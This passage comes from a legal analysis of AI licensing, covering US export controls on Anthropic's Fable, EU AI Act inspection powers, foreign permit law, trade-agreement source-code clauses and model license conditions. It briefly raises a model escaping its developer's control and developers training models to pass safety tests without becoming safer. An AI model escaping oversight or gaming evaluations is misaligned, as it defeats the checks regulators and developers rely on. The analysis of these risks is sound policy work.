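OpenAI's case is less clear, since no known order required it to wait. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. That is a reasonable inference, but it does not prove that anyone threatened OpenAI. A company might also delay a launch because it takes the danger seriously or wants good relations with a large customer. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, leaves open how voluntary review can be after the export controls.

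It is also unclear who makes these decisions. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, by then known as CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. That reporting line would be relevant evidence if a developer later alleged political pressure.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

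Lutnick relied on two powers. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department inform a company that it needs a license because an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the government has often sent such "is informed" letters to chip companies. Earlier letters concerned particular customers or destinations, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national in the world.

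A more basic objection is that a customer who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

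The government has two replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the first, that competitors can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But it notes that under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code isn't a "deemed export", even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests the second, that some answers might be controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use a cyberweapon. That would justify controlling certain answers more easily than banning all access. Rozenshtein still calls the legal framework plausible on its face, and the government would have had a strong case if it had controlled only the weights.

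### The claims that survive section 4821

In an APA case, *Loper Bright* would require a court to decide for itself what "export" means. But 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts most export-control decisions from the APA's rules on public comment, licensing procedure and judicial review. Anthropic therefore had no right under section 558(c) to a warning and a chance to comply, and it could not argue under the APA that the letter was arbitrary.

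A company can still claim that officials acted entirely outside their statutory powers. The Supreme Court made such claims very difficult to win in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) by requiring a violation of a specific prohibition in a statute. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a claim of this kind from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had put on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labor. The company argued that the 2018 act did not allow blacklisting on human rights grounds, but the court found no clear violation.

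Anthropic's best argument of this kind might have been procedural. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. If the statute clearly requires that process even for interim controls, challenging its omission is more promising than disputing the meaning of "export", on which reasonable lawyers differ.

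Constitutional claims also survive, so a developer could argue that the controls restricted speech, punished it for its opinions or denied it due process. It could also seek compensation for a taking under the Tucker Act, although a claim over an 18-day interruption would very likely fail under *Penn Central*. A company also gets a formal hearing before the department can fine it for violating export controls.

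Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable, sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the ban exceeded the 2018 act. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes that Legion dropped the suit once the models were back. As a result, no court ruled on the claim.

Courts often end such cases when the government backs down. In 2007, the D.C. Circuit dismissed a company's appeal because the State Department had ended its policy of refusing the company arms export licenses. But in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), about a man whom the FBI had removed from the No Fly List, the Supreme Court held that a case continues unless the government shows it can't reasonably be expected to do the same thing again. In his letter, Lutnick expressly left open the possibility of new controls, so Anthropic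 or Legion would have had a good argument for continuing its case.

### When a request becomes a threat

In 1956 Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from obscene books. The commission had no power to ban anything, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled for the publishers because "thinly veiled threats" had suppressed the books as effectively as a formal ban would have, without any of its safeguards.

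The modern test comes from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to go easy on the insurance market Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, viewed in context, a reasonable person could understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts look at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the target perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Officials may still try to persuade. (In July 2025 an appeals court dismissed the damages claim against Vullo anyway, because it thought the law had not been clear enough when she acted.)

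Two of these factors favor a developer on the known facts of the GPT-5.6 release. The government had just shown that it could force a model offline, and OpenAI publicly attributed the delay to the government's request. But nobody has published the request, so its tone and whether it mentioned consequences are unknown.

The greater difficulty is showing that the pressure was aimed at speech, as *Vullo* requires, because officials could credibly say they were worried about hacking. A demand to make a model's political answers friendlier to the president would meet that requirement far more easily.

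Customers could try to sue if the developer did not. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social media users who blamed federal officials for platforms' decisions to remove their posts, because the users could not show that the officials had caused those decisions. OpenAI's statement would have made causation easier for GPT-5.6 customers to prove, but they would still have had to convince a court that the First Amendment protected access to the model.

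Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department does not involve that unsettled question. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and publicly defended its refusal. In response, the department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction because she thought the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. EFF estimates that the sanctions would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. In April, however, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another statute while it considered the company's challenge.

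The protected speech in a retaliation claim is what the company's leaders said, so a court need not decide whether a model's output is speech. The government may buy AI from someone else if it dislikes Anthropic's terms, but it may not use its other powers to punish the company for explaining them. Anthropic could have made the same argument about the June letter. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar ones on models with comparable hacking abilities. But the Amazon report gave officials a reason unrelated to anything Anthropic had said, and the company would have had to show that they would not have imposed the controls without the retaliatory motive.

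### Why companies accept the terms

Anthropic sued the Pentagon but negotiated with the Commerce Department. The cost of waiting for a court ruling explains the difference. Suppose a new model earns $10 million a day and a judge needs 60 days to decide whether to lift a ban. The developer loses $600 million even if it wins, and usually can't recover lost profits from the government. Promising early access and some computing time might cost $50 million a year. Nvidia made a similar calculation about the government's share of its chip sales.

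The FCC has reviewed mergers this way for decades. To get the FCC's approval to buy another company's broadcasting or telephone licenses, a company must show that the deal serves the public interest. If the commission isn't satisfied, it can send the deal to a hearing, which few mergers survive because financing expires and partners leave. So companies offer nominally voluntary commitments, and the FCC makes them conditions of its approval.

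These commitments can go further than the FCC's ordinary powers. In April 2010 the appeals court in Washington ruled that the FCC had no authority to punish Comcast for slowing some customers' internet traffic. Nine months later, to get approval to take over NBC Universal, Comcast agreed to follow the FCC's new rules on equal treatment of traffic for seven years, even if a court struck them down. When a court struck down most of the rules in 2014, Comcast was still bound by its commitment.

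Challenges have to come from someone with less to lose than the company that accepted the conditions. Charter accepted several conditions when it bought Time Warner Cable in 2016, and it did not sue. A free-market think tank and some of Charter's customers sued instead, arguing that the conditions raised customers' bills. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. FCC* (2020), the appeals court in Washington ruled that some of the customers could challenge two of the conditions. The court set both aside because the FCC had declined to defend them on the merits. Legion's suit was a similar attempt by a customer.

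Merger commitments obtained this way can also affect speech. In July 2025 the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, which owns CBS, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at the network. A direct order to appoint one would have raised an obvious First Amendment problem, but Skydance wanted the deal and had no reason to object.

### Is a bargain better than a ban?

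Philip Hamburger, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *Purchasing Submission* (2021) that the government increasingly rules through such deals. Under the Constitution, Congress makes laws and courts settle disputes, and an official who negotiates a promise bypasses both. Hamburger argues that consent doesn't solve this, because constitutional limits belong to the whole public, and one company can't waive them to give the government a power it doesn't have. Hamburger also worries about deals in which a company agrees to control other people on the government's behalf.

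To get Fable back online, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and the customers affected had no part in the negotiations.

Defenders of bargaining reply that it is faster and milder than the alternatives. Fable was back in 18 days with one new filter, whereas a federal rule often takes more than a year. *Agency Threats* (2011), by Tim Wu of Columbia, defends informal warnings in industries that are changing quickly, where a formal rule may be outdated or wrong by the time it takes effect. Frontier AI is a clear example of such an industry.

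That reply is persuasive for a real emergency, but it depends on the government having had legal power to impose the ban. If it did not, the bargain was harsher than the law allowed. Anthropic's finding that older models could write the same exploit also suggests that the concession may have added little safety. The case for speed weakens with time, and it doesn't explain why the August framework is still secret. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a statute under which emergency orders would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. This would keep much of the speed and let courts review the result.

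### After the pressure ends

Anthropic's commitments may last only as long as the pressure that produced them. Lutnick's letter lists them as reasons for lifting the controls, but their details are unpublished, so a court would probably not treat them as a contract. If Anthropic broke them, the Commerce Department's remedy would be to reimpose the license requirement, though there are legal doubts about its power to do so. A later administration could also choose not to. In September Lutnick told Axios that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side" (*Lutnick*, 2026), which suggests that enforcement may depend as much on the company's relationship with the government as on the terms.

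| Commitment | What enforces it now | If the government loses interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June promises | The threat of new export controls | Probably unenforceable |
| Hiring an auditor under the September accord | Publicity and fear of official displeasure | The company can stop |
| A commitment in an FCC merger order | FCC fines and other sanctions | Remains a legal duty until it expires |
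| A safety framework published under California's SB 53 | The state attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Remains a legal duty until the company revises the framework |

The FCC has used its power to enforce merger commitments. In 2012 Comcast paid $800,000 to settle charges that it had not properly marketed the stand-alone internet service it had promised in the NBC deal.

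General law fills a little of the gap for AI companies. The FTC can act against a developer that falsely tells customers it has an independent auditor, because that is deceptive. Investors could sue over a similar false statement in a securities filing. Neither remedy prevents a company from openly dropping a commitment.

California's SB 53 offers a firmer way to make the accord binding. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that wrote its auditing promise into its framework would be legally required to keep it, regardless of what the federal government did. The company could still revise the framework, but it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days.

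## Limits in Europe, Britain, Germany, China and trade agreements

The US Supreme Court has applied its nexus and proportionality tests only to land-use permits. European courts apply similar tests to official demands of every kind, so a developer there wouldn't have to persuade a judge to extend them to AI. But European judges rarely overturn a law meant to protect public safety.

### What the European Commission can demand

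The EU's AI Act does not license general-purpose models, so companies may release them without permission. Developers of the most capable models must still test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can intervene if it thinks a developer has not met its obligations.

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. *Article 92* allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. *Article 93* allows the Commission to "request" that a developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The request is hard to refuse because fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan,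 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems in July but left the three articles unchanged. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). But Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July.

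Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission may demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it when evaluating the model. It may demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and outside experts must keep what they learn confidential.

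Article 5(3) is the most legally doubtful part of the regulation. It lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the developer appears to have broken the AI Act and there is a risk of serious damage. The Act doesn't mention interim measures against general-purpose models. It only authorizes the Commission to set "detailed arrangements" and "procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to fines, and an emergency ban is hard to describe as either.

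In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission may use implementing rules to add detail to a law but not to supplement or amend it. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so Article 5(3) only settles the timing. However, EU legislators wrote the Commission's interim powers over large online platforms into the Digital Services Act itself, and a developer could fairly ask why they didn't do the same here.

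Developers also have a right to be heard. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives them the procedural rights in the EU's product-safety rules. Those rules normally allow at least ten working days to respond before officials act. If the Commission proposes a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to respond.

### Proportionality and the rights of businesses

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) and the right to property (Article 17). Officials may limit either right if the limit has a basis in law, leaves the core of the right intact and is proportionate. A measure is proportionate only if it is suitable for its purpose, no milder measure would work as well, and its burden does not outweigh its benefit.

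Courts apply these tests leniently to legislation. In *Fedesa* (1990), drug makers and others challenged a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. The Court of Justice upheld the ban, saying it would overturn such a policy choice only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate".

The case closest to forced sharing of company assets is *Sky Österreich* (2013). Sky had bought exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria. EU law required it to let the public broadcaster, ORF, use short extracts in news programs, and ORF had to pay only the extra cost of access, which was zero. The Court upheld the rule because the public had an interest in the news and the extracts were short. Sky's property claim failed because it had bought the rights after the law took effect, much as Monsanto could not complain about data it submitted after 1978.

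*Scarlet Extended v SABAM* (2011) would help a developer more. A Belgian music-rights society wanted a court to make an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated files, permanently and at its own expense. The Court of Justice held that such an order would seriously infringe the provider's freedom to conduct its business and would also endanger customers' privacy and freedom of information. An AI regulator that wanted a permanent feed of everything a model does would need to explain why a narrower system would not work.

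The test for a milder alternative also makes demanding a copy of the weights harder to justify in Europe than under *Monsanto*, which requires only a rational relation to a legitimate interest. If evaluators could run the same tests on the developer's computers, the Commission should have to show why it needs a copy. The implementing regulation wisely refers to "access" to weights and doesn't expressly require developers to hand over a copy.

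### Entering a developer's offices in Europe

Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials enter a building, but the new Article 75a, added by the July amendments, lets AI Office staff enter business premises in the EU, copy data, question employees and seal rooms. Staff may use these powers only to supervise AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. Because the powers cover premises in the EU, they have little effect on a frontier developer whose researchers all work in California.

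Under the amendments, national law determines whether officials need a judge's permission. If they do, the judge checks that the planned measures are "neither arbitrary nor excessive" but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the decision to inspect.

The formula comes from competition law. In *Hoechst* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the fundamental right to respect for the home did not cover business premises, but that companies were still protected against arbitrary or disproportionate intrusion. In *Société Colas Est v France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, ruled that the right can cover a company's offices. French investigators had searched 56 road-building companies without warrants and taken thousands of documents, and the court held that the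 searches had violated the right. Later that year, in *Roquette Frères*, the Court of Justice took account of that ruling and set out what a national judge must check.

European law does not always require a warrant to inspect a company. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted inspections without one because the company could get full court review afterward. But the Commission had told its inspectors about a second suspicion that its inspection decision did not cover, and they found documents about it. The Court annulled the two later inspections that resulted. An evaluator who enters to check a chatbot's labeling, for example, shouldn't use the visit to search for evidence about a different model.

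### Britain's planning cases

Britain has no license for frontier models, and its AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation, so Anthropic could decline to submit a model in September. British courts have developed the law on conditions mainly in planning cases. The planning statute lets councils grant permission subject to "such conditions as they think fit", so the courts have had to infer limits from the statute's purpose.

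The main tests come from *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1981). A condition on planning permission must serve a planning purpose, fairly and reasonably relate to the permitted development, and not be so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have imposed it. In that case, a company had permission to store rubber in two wartime aircraft hangars, on condition that it demolish them by the end of 1972. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled the condition invalid because demolition was not sufficiently related to the change of use the council had permitted.

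In the UK Supreme Court's *DB Symmetry Ltd and another v Swindon Borough Council* (2022), a developer had permission to build a business park on farmland near Swindon. The council argued that one of the 50 conditions made the developer open its access roads to the public. The court unanimously held that a planning condition can't do that. Parliament had given councils two ways to obtain a public road, by negotiating an agreement or by compulsory purchase with compensation, and a council could not avoid paying by using a condition instead. (The judges then read the disputed condition as only setting standards for building the roads, so it survived.)

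Under the ruling, a council can still seek such a concession by negotiating a "planning obligation", in which the developer promises land or money, and it may refuse permission if the developer won't agree. The promise can count as a reason to grant permission only if it is necessary to make the development acceptable, directly related to the development, and fair in scale and kind. The UK Supreme Court admitted that this may look like Hobson's choice but thought there was a fundamental difference between a voluntary act and an imposed condition. A company with a billion-dollar model awaiting approval would probably see less of a difference.

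The limits on conditions extend beyond land use. In *Mixnam's Properties v Chertsey Urban District Council* (1964), the House of Lords considered a caravan site license whose conditions controlled rents and gave residents security of tenure. The licensing statute put no explicit limit on conditions, but the judges held that these conditions went beyond the statute's purpose, which was to regulate the use of the site. A British AI agency with a general power to set conditions would face the same argument if it tried to regulate a developer's prices.

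A license condition that requires payment needs even clearer legal authority than other conditions. Soon after the First World War, Britain's Food Controller licensed a dairy company to buy milk on condition that it pay two pence a gallon. The company agreed, then refused to pay. In *Attorney-General v Wilts United Dairies* (1922), the House of Lords held that the charge was a tax that Parliament had not authorized, and that the company's agreement made no difference. The US government's original demand for 15 percent of Nvidia's chip sales would have been easy to challenge under that rule.

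Even a payment that a developer volunteers can invalidate a planning permission. In *Wright v Forest of Dean* (2019), a wind turbine developer offered to donate part of its turnover to the local community each year, and the council made the donation a condition. The Supreme Court quashed the permission because the money had no planning purpose. By the same reasoning, an AI company should not be able to improve its chances of a license by promising to build a factory.

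Courts use all these rules to interpret statutes. Parliament can override the rules with clear enough wording, because British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. They can declare an Act incompatible with human rights, including the right to property, but it stays in force unless Parliament changes it.

### Germany's ban on unrelated bargains

The AI Act leaves Germany little room for its own license, because it harmonizes the rules on general-purpose models and gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce them. German law is more useful as a model for drafters, because its Administrative Procedure Act states in a few sentences the rules that American courts have worked out over decades, and applies them to permits generally.

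Under Section 36, if an applicant has a legal right to a permit, officials may add a condition only when a law allows it or when the condition ensures that the applicant meets the legal requirements. If officials have discretion to refuse the permit, they can add conditions more freely, but no condition may defeat the permit's purpose. A legislature that wanted officials to have flexibility in setting conditions on AI licenses would therefore have to make the licenses discretionary. If it were worried about officials' leverage, it would give every qualified developer a right to a license.

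Section 56 covers agreements in which someone promises an authority something in return for an official act. The promise must be for a specified purpose and help the authority perform its public tasks. It must also be reasonable in the circumstances and factually connected to the official act. If the applicant had a right to the act anyway, the authority may ask only for what it could have imposed as a condition under section 36. German lawyers call these limits the ban on coupling.

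The Federal Administrative Court applied the ban in 2000 to a town that had agreed to include a landowner's property in a building plan. In return, the owner paid toward the upkeep of the town's playgrounds. The court held the agreement void because the playgrounds had no factual connection to the plan. The fact that the town could no longer undo its side of the agreement did not by itself entitle it to keep the money.

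German law is stricter than the British approach because a company can challenge a promise even after making it. If section 56 applied to Anthropic's June deal with the US Commerce Department, early access to models and computing power for testing them would be closely connected to lifting controls on a dangerous model. A promise of computing power for the government's general research would be harder to defend, and a German court could release the company from it.

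### China's ban on demanding technology

China amended its Administrative License Law in April 2019, during a trade dispute in which the United States accused it of forcing foreign companies to hand over technology. Article 31 now forbids officials to make technology transfer a condition of a license, or to demand it directly or indirectly while handling an application. Officials who break the rule can face discipline. Another amended article requires officials and outside reviewers to keep applicants' trade secrets confidential, with exceptions that include national security and major public interests.

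On its face, this is a clearer ban than anything in US law. But it might not apply to generative AI services, because China regulates them through registration. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. Regulators can also ask the company to explain the sources and scale of its training data, its labeling rules and how its algorithms work.

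In practice, a chatbot that hasn't completed this process can't lawfully launch to the public, so the filing works much like a license. The Administrative License Law defines a license by its function, as permission that officials grant after examining an application. A company could argue that the registration meets that definition and that the ban on technology transfer therefore applies. Officials would point to the word "filing" in the 2023 measures, and could also argue that explaining an algorithm to a regulator doesn't transfer it. No published court decision appears to have settled either point.

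The technology ban also does not limit political conditions. The 2023 measures require services to uphold "core socialist values", and companies test their models' answers on political subjects before registering. A US court would almost certainly reject such a condition on free speech grounds.

### Source code in trade agreements

Some trade agreements limit what a government may demand from foreign software companies. The most important clause for American law is Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), as published in the International Trade Administration's *Chapter 19 Digital Trade* (2023). It bars each country from requiring access to source code owned by a person of another member country, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software.

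Article 14.17 is the equivalent clause in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain but not the United States. It comes from the TPP, an earlier draft of the pact. IP-Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 Free Software* (2015) reproduces the text, which protects only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure.

| Agreement | What a government may not require | What a regulator may still do |
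|---|---|---|
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Obtain them for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, with safeguards against disclosure |
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, on the same terms | Order changes to the code so that it complies with the law, but with no general right to see it |
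| EU–UK trade agreement, Article 207 | Source code owned by the other side's companies | Obtain it under laws protecting the public safety of users online, with safeguards |

Recent American trade agreements contain similar language. The agreement signed with Malaysia in October 2025 bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to transfer or give access to technology or source code as a condition of doing business there, but imposes no matching duty on the United States. Agreements the United States signed with other countries in early 2026 have much the same terms. These deals offered relief from emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court has since ruled unlawful in *Learning Resources*, so they are less secure than USMCA.

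### Would a demand for weights or code breach these clauses?

If Congress required every developer to give the licensing agency its training code and model weights before releasing a model, USMCA would not help most of the companies affected, because they would be American and the agreement protects only software owned by a person of another member country. A Canadian developer selling in the United States could ask its government to act, and an American developer could do the same about a Canadian license.

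The training code is plainly source code, but the weights probably are not. USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", and a file of numbers produced by training doesn't fit that description well. Nor is it an algorithm "expressed in" source code. A developer could reply that the clause exists to protect valuable software secrets and that the weights are the developer's most valuable secret, but treaty interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, and the drafters chose fairly technical ones.

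Whether the clause applies also depends on which act the license covers. A release license would make access a condition of distributing or selling the software, which the clause forbids. The clause applies less clearly to a training license, because training a model is not importing, distributing or selling it, and the developer needs the license before the finished model exists.

If the clause applies, the exception for regulators should cover most safety testing. Examining one named model before release looks like a "specific" examination. A footnote provides that the disclosure does not affect the code's status as a trade secret. A rule requiring every developer to deposit its code permanently in a government archive would be much harder to defend. The exception covers only disclosure to a "regulatory body" or in connection with a court case, so a private verification organization might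 not qualify unless it was acting for the agency.

Governments have two other defenses. USMCA's digital trade chapter does not apply to information a government holds, or that someone else processes for it, or to measures for collecting that information. Britain's agreement with Australia has a similar exclusion, according to the UK Government's *UK-Australia Free Trade Agreement (FTA) Chapter 14 Digital Trade*. This is the weaker defense, because if demanding source code counted as collecting information, the source-code clause would forbid almost nothing. The better defense is the agreement's security exception, which lets a country take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security. A license aimed at bioweapons and cyberattacks fits that exception well.

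A CPTPP member would have less room. If Britain made a Japanese developer show its training code before releasing a popular chatbot, it couldn't rely on an express exception for regulators and would need the pact's general exceptions for health or security. Public Citizen's *TPP Ecommerce Chapter Analysis* notes that countries could list laws exempt from the source-code rule. But frontier AI did not exist as an industry when the agreement took effect, and the analysis warns that relying on listed exemptions limits future rules even for such industries.

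The Monitor's *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab* argues that Article 19.16 of USMCA (called CUSMA in Canada) could impede efforts to control new AI products. A witness told Canada's parliament that the clause made access to code difficult or potentially impossible, but conceded that nobody had tested it (openparliament.ca). The witness's claim overstates the problem for a regulator examining one model at a time. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, defends the clause as protection against forced disclosure.

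The three countries began a joint review of USMCA in 2026, but ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) had found no change in force by 18 October. A developer could not sue in an American court over even a clear breach, because the statute implementing USMCA bars private lawsuits based on the agreement. The developer would have to persuade its own government to start a dispute, and that government might want the same access to models.

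## How to write an AI license that courts will uphold

Careful wording can protect an AI licensing law from many of the lawsuits developers might bring. Courts rarely forbid a safety concession outright. They usually ask whether Congress authorized it and whether the developer had a fair chance to understand and contest it. But a clause that reassures a judge often leaves officials less free to deal with a danger that Congress didn't foresee.

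### Eight conditions and their weak points

Suppose Congress creates a licensing office in the Commerce Department and forbids developers to release a frontier model without a license. The statute attaches eight conditions to the license. The exposure column below estimates how likely a court is to strike down each condition if Congress enacts it as worded on the left. The last column describes wording that would lower the risk.

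| License condition | Main legal threat | Exposure | Wording that lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a published safety framework | Free speech, if officials dictate the developer's opinions about risk | Low | List the topics to cover, and let the developer assess the risk in its own words |
| Pass specified tests before release | Free speech, because the developer needs approval first | Medium | Name the dangers to test for; make the office approve within 45 days or ask a court to block the release |
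| Report incidents within 72 hours | Statutory power, if the office stretches the word "incident" | Low | Define incidents in a closed list; start the clock when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred |
| Admit an outside auditor | Unlawful delegation, if the auditor has the last word | Low | Let the auditor report and recommend, but only the office decide |
| Give a government evaluator access to the weights on site | Takings and unreasonable searches | Medium | Limit access to testing for listed dangers on the developer's computers; forbid copying; settle disputes before any fine |
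| Keep capability growth within a set bound | Arbitrary or unclear limits, because nobody can predict capabilities exactly | High | Limit computing power instead, by a formula in the statute that expires after two years |
| Pay an oversight fee | Taxation without clear authority from Congress | Low | Base the fee on revenue and cap the total at 105 percent of the office's budget |
| Stop on an emergency order | Due process | Medium | Require written findings, a hearing within 30 days and automatic expiry after 45 |

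The growth bound is risky even though Congress lists it, because the office still has to choose both the measure and the number. It would help to put a formula in the statute, such as a ban on any training run that uses more than three times the computing power of the developer's largest run in the previous year. But that limit would not stop a new training method from doubling a model's abilities on the same chips, so the version that is easiest to defend in court may also be the least useful for safety.

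A license needs a precise definition of a reportable incident from the start. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, but that the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled four years later. Developers and legislators also disagree about how quickly incidents should be reported. Anthropic (2026) proposed a 15-day deadline in its *Advanced AI Framework*. A shorter deadline makes reports less accurate, but the July FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives sensibly addresses this by letting developers amend them.

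That text also has usable wording for audits. A developer would have to give its compliance auditor whatever is "reasonably necessary" for the job, but it could ban copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read files at the developer's premises. Developers might use these restrictions to obstruct an audit. As a simple remedy, the bill's separate rules for verification organizations require each organization to describe in its report any material limit on its access. The model license should require the same of every auditor.

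### What a refusal should stop

Refusing a license could stop a developer from training a model, using it in-house, releasing it or offering it for certain purposes. The model license covers release. Licensing release invites a stronger free speech challenge than licensing training would, but it gives the office better evidence and the developer a weaker takings claim.

A model can escape its developer's control, or help design a more dangerous successor, without ever being released to customers. The conditions on reporting, audits and evaluator access should therefore cover internal use from the start of any training run above the threshold. The emergency power should also cover training and internal use, as it does in the July FRONTIER text.

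A refusal can also be partial. Under the July text, an emergency order can be limited to particular users, purposes or ways of reaching the model, or to the period when certain safeguards are missing. A licensing office with the same flexibility could let hospitals and power companies use a model to find flaws in their own software while keeping it from the general public. A court would probably uphold a partial refusal more readily than a total ban. But officials who chose the users by name could reward companies they liked, so the statute should make them choose by category.

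The July text's rule on which models an emergency suspension covers is too broad to copy. Unless the order provides otherwise, a suspension would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. Developers often train new models on text generated by older ones, so a single order could suspend a company's next models before anyone had tested them. Automatic suspension makes sense for modified copies of a dangerous model, but the government should have to make a separate finding before suspending a new one.

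### Fixed lists and flexible terms

Listing conditions in the statute protects the office from the charge that it invented them, but lists go out of date. Congress can reduce that problem by naming the dangers in the statute and letting the office choose the tests through public rulemaking. A duty to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would then stay in force while the office replaced a test that every model had learned to pass. The office should also be able to raise or lower the computing threshold, perhaps down to a minimum set by Congress.

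Some phrases are too vague even for a list. The licensing framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in 2023, which also covered models used for facial recognition, required developers to maintain programs for "data governance", according to the Office of Sen. Blumenthal. That could mean protecting personal information, respecting copyright or removing weapons research from training data, so a developer could fairly ask which harm the condition was meant to prevent.

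Congress must also decide whether every developer gets the same terms. Terms written for one model fit its risks better, but negotiating them gives officials a chance to demand unrelated favors. Anthropic recommends holding all models of equivalent capability to the same standards and ignoring anything unrelated to their risks. The company has an obvious interest in this rule because the June export controls applied to it alone, but the rule would protect its competitors equally.

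Test results can help fit uniform terms to individual models. Every model would undergo the same basic tests, and any that scored above a set level in virology, for example, would be subject to extra conditions on biology. Congress could also forbid the office to request or consider promises outside the statutory list, which goes a little further than Germany's ban on unrelated bargains. The office could then no longer resolve an unusual problem by accepting a promise that isn't on the list. An emergency order could still specify a fix, and the July FRONTIER text requires the order to specify one whenever a fix would remove the danger.

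A general duty to prevent catastrophe would be vulnerable after the San Francisco sewage case, so the license should set limits on the developer's own model, such as a maximum score on a bioweapons test. Developers may train their models to pass the test without making them safer. To make this harder, the office can publish the method and the passing score but keep the questions secret, as examiners in other fields do.

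A developer that meets every license condition should not be fined if something still goes wrong, but victims can still be allowed to sue. Anthropic itself accepts that complying with a federal safety regime shouldn't make a developer immune under state law.

### Findings that tie each condition to a harm

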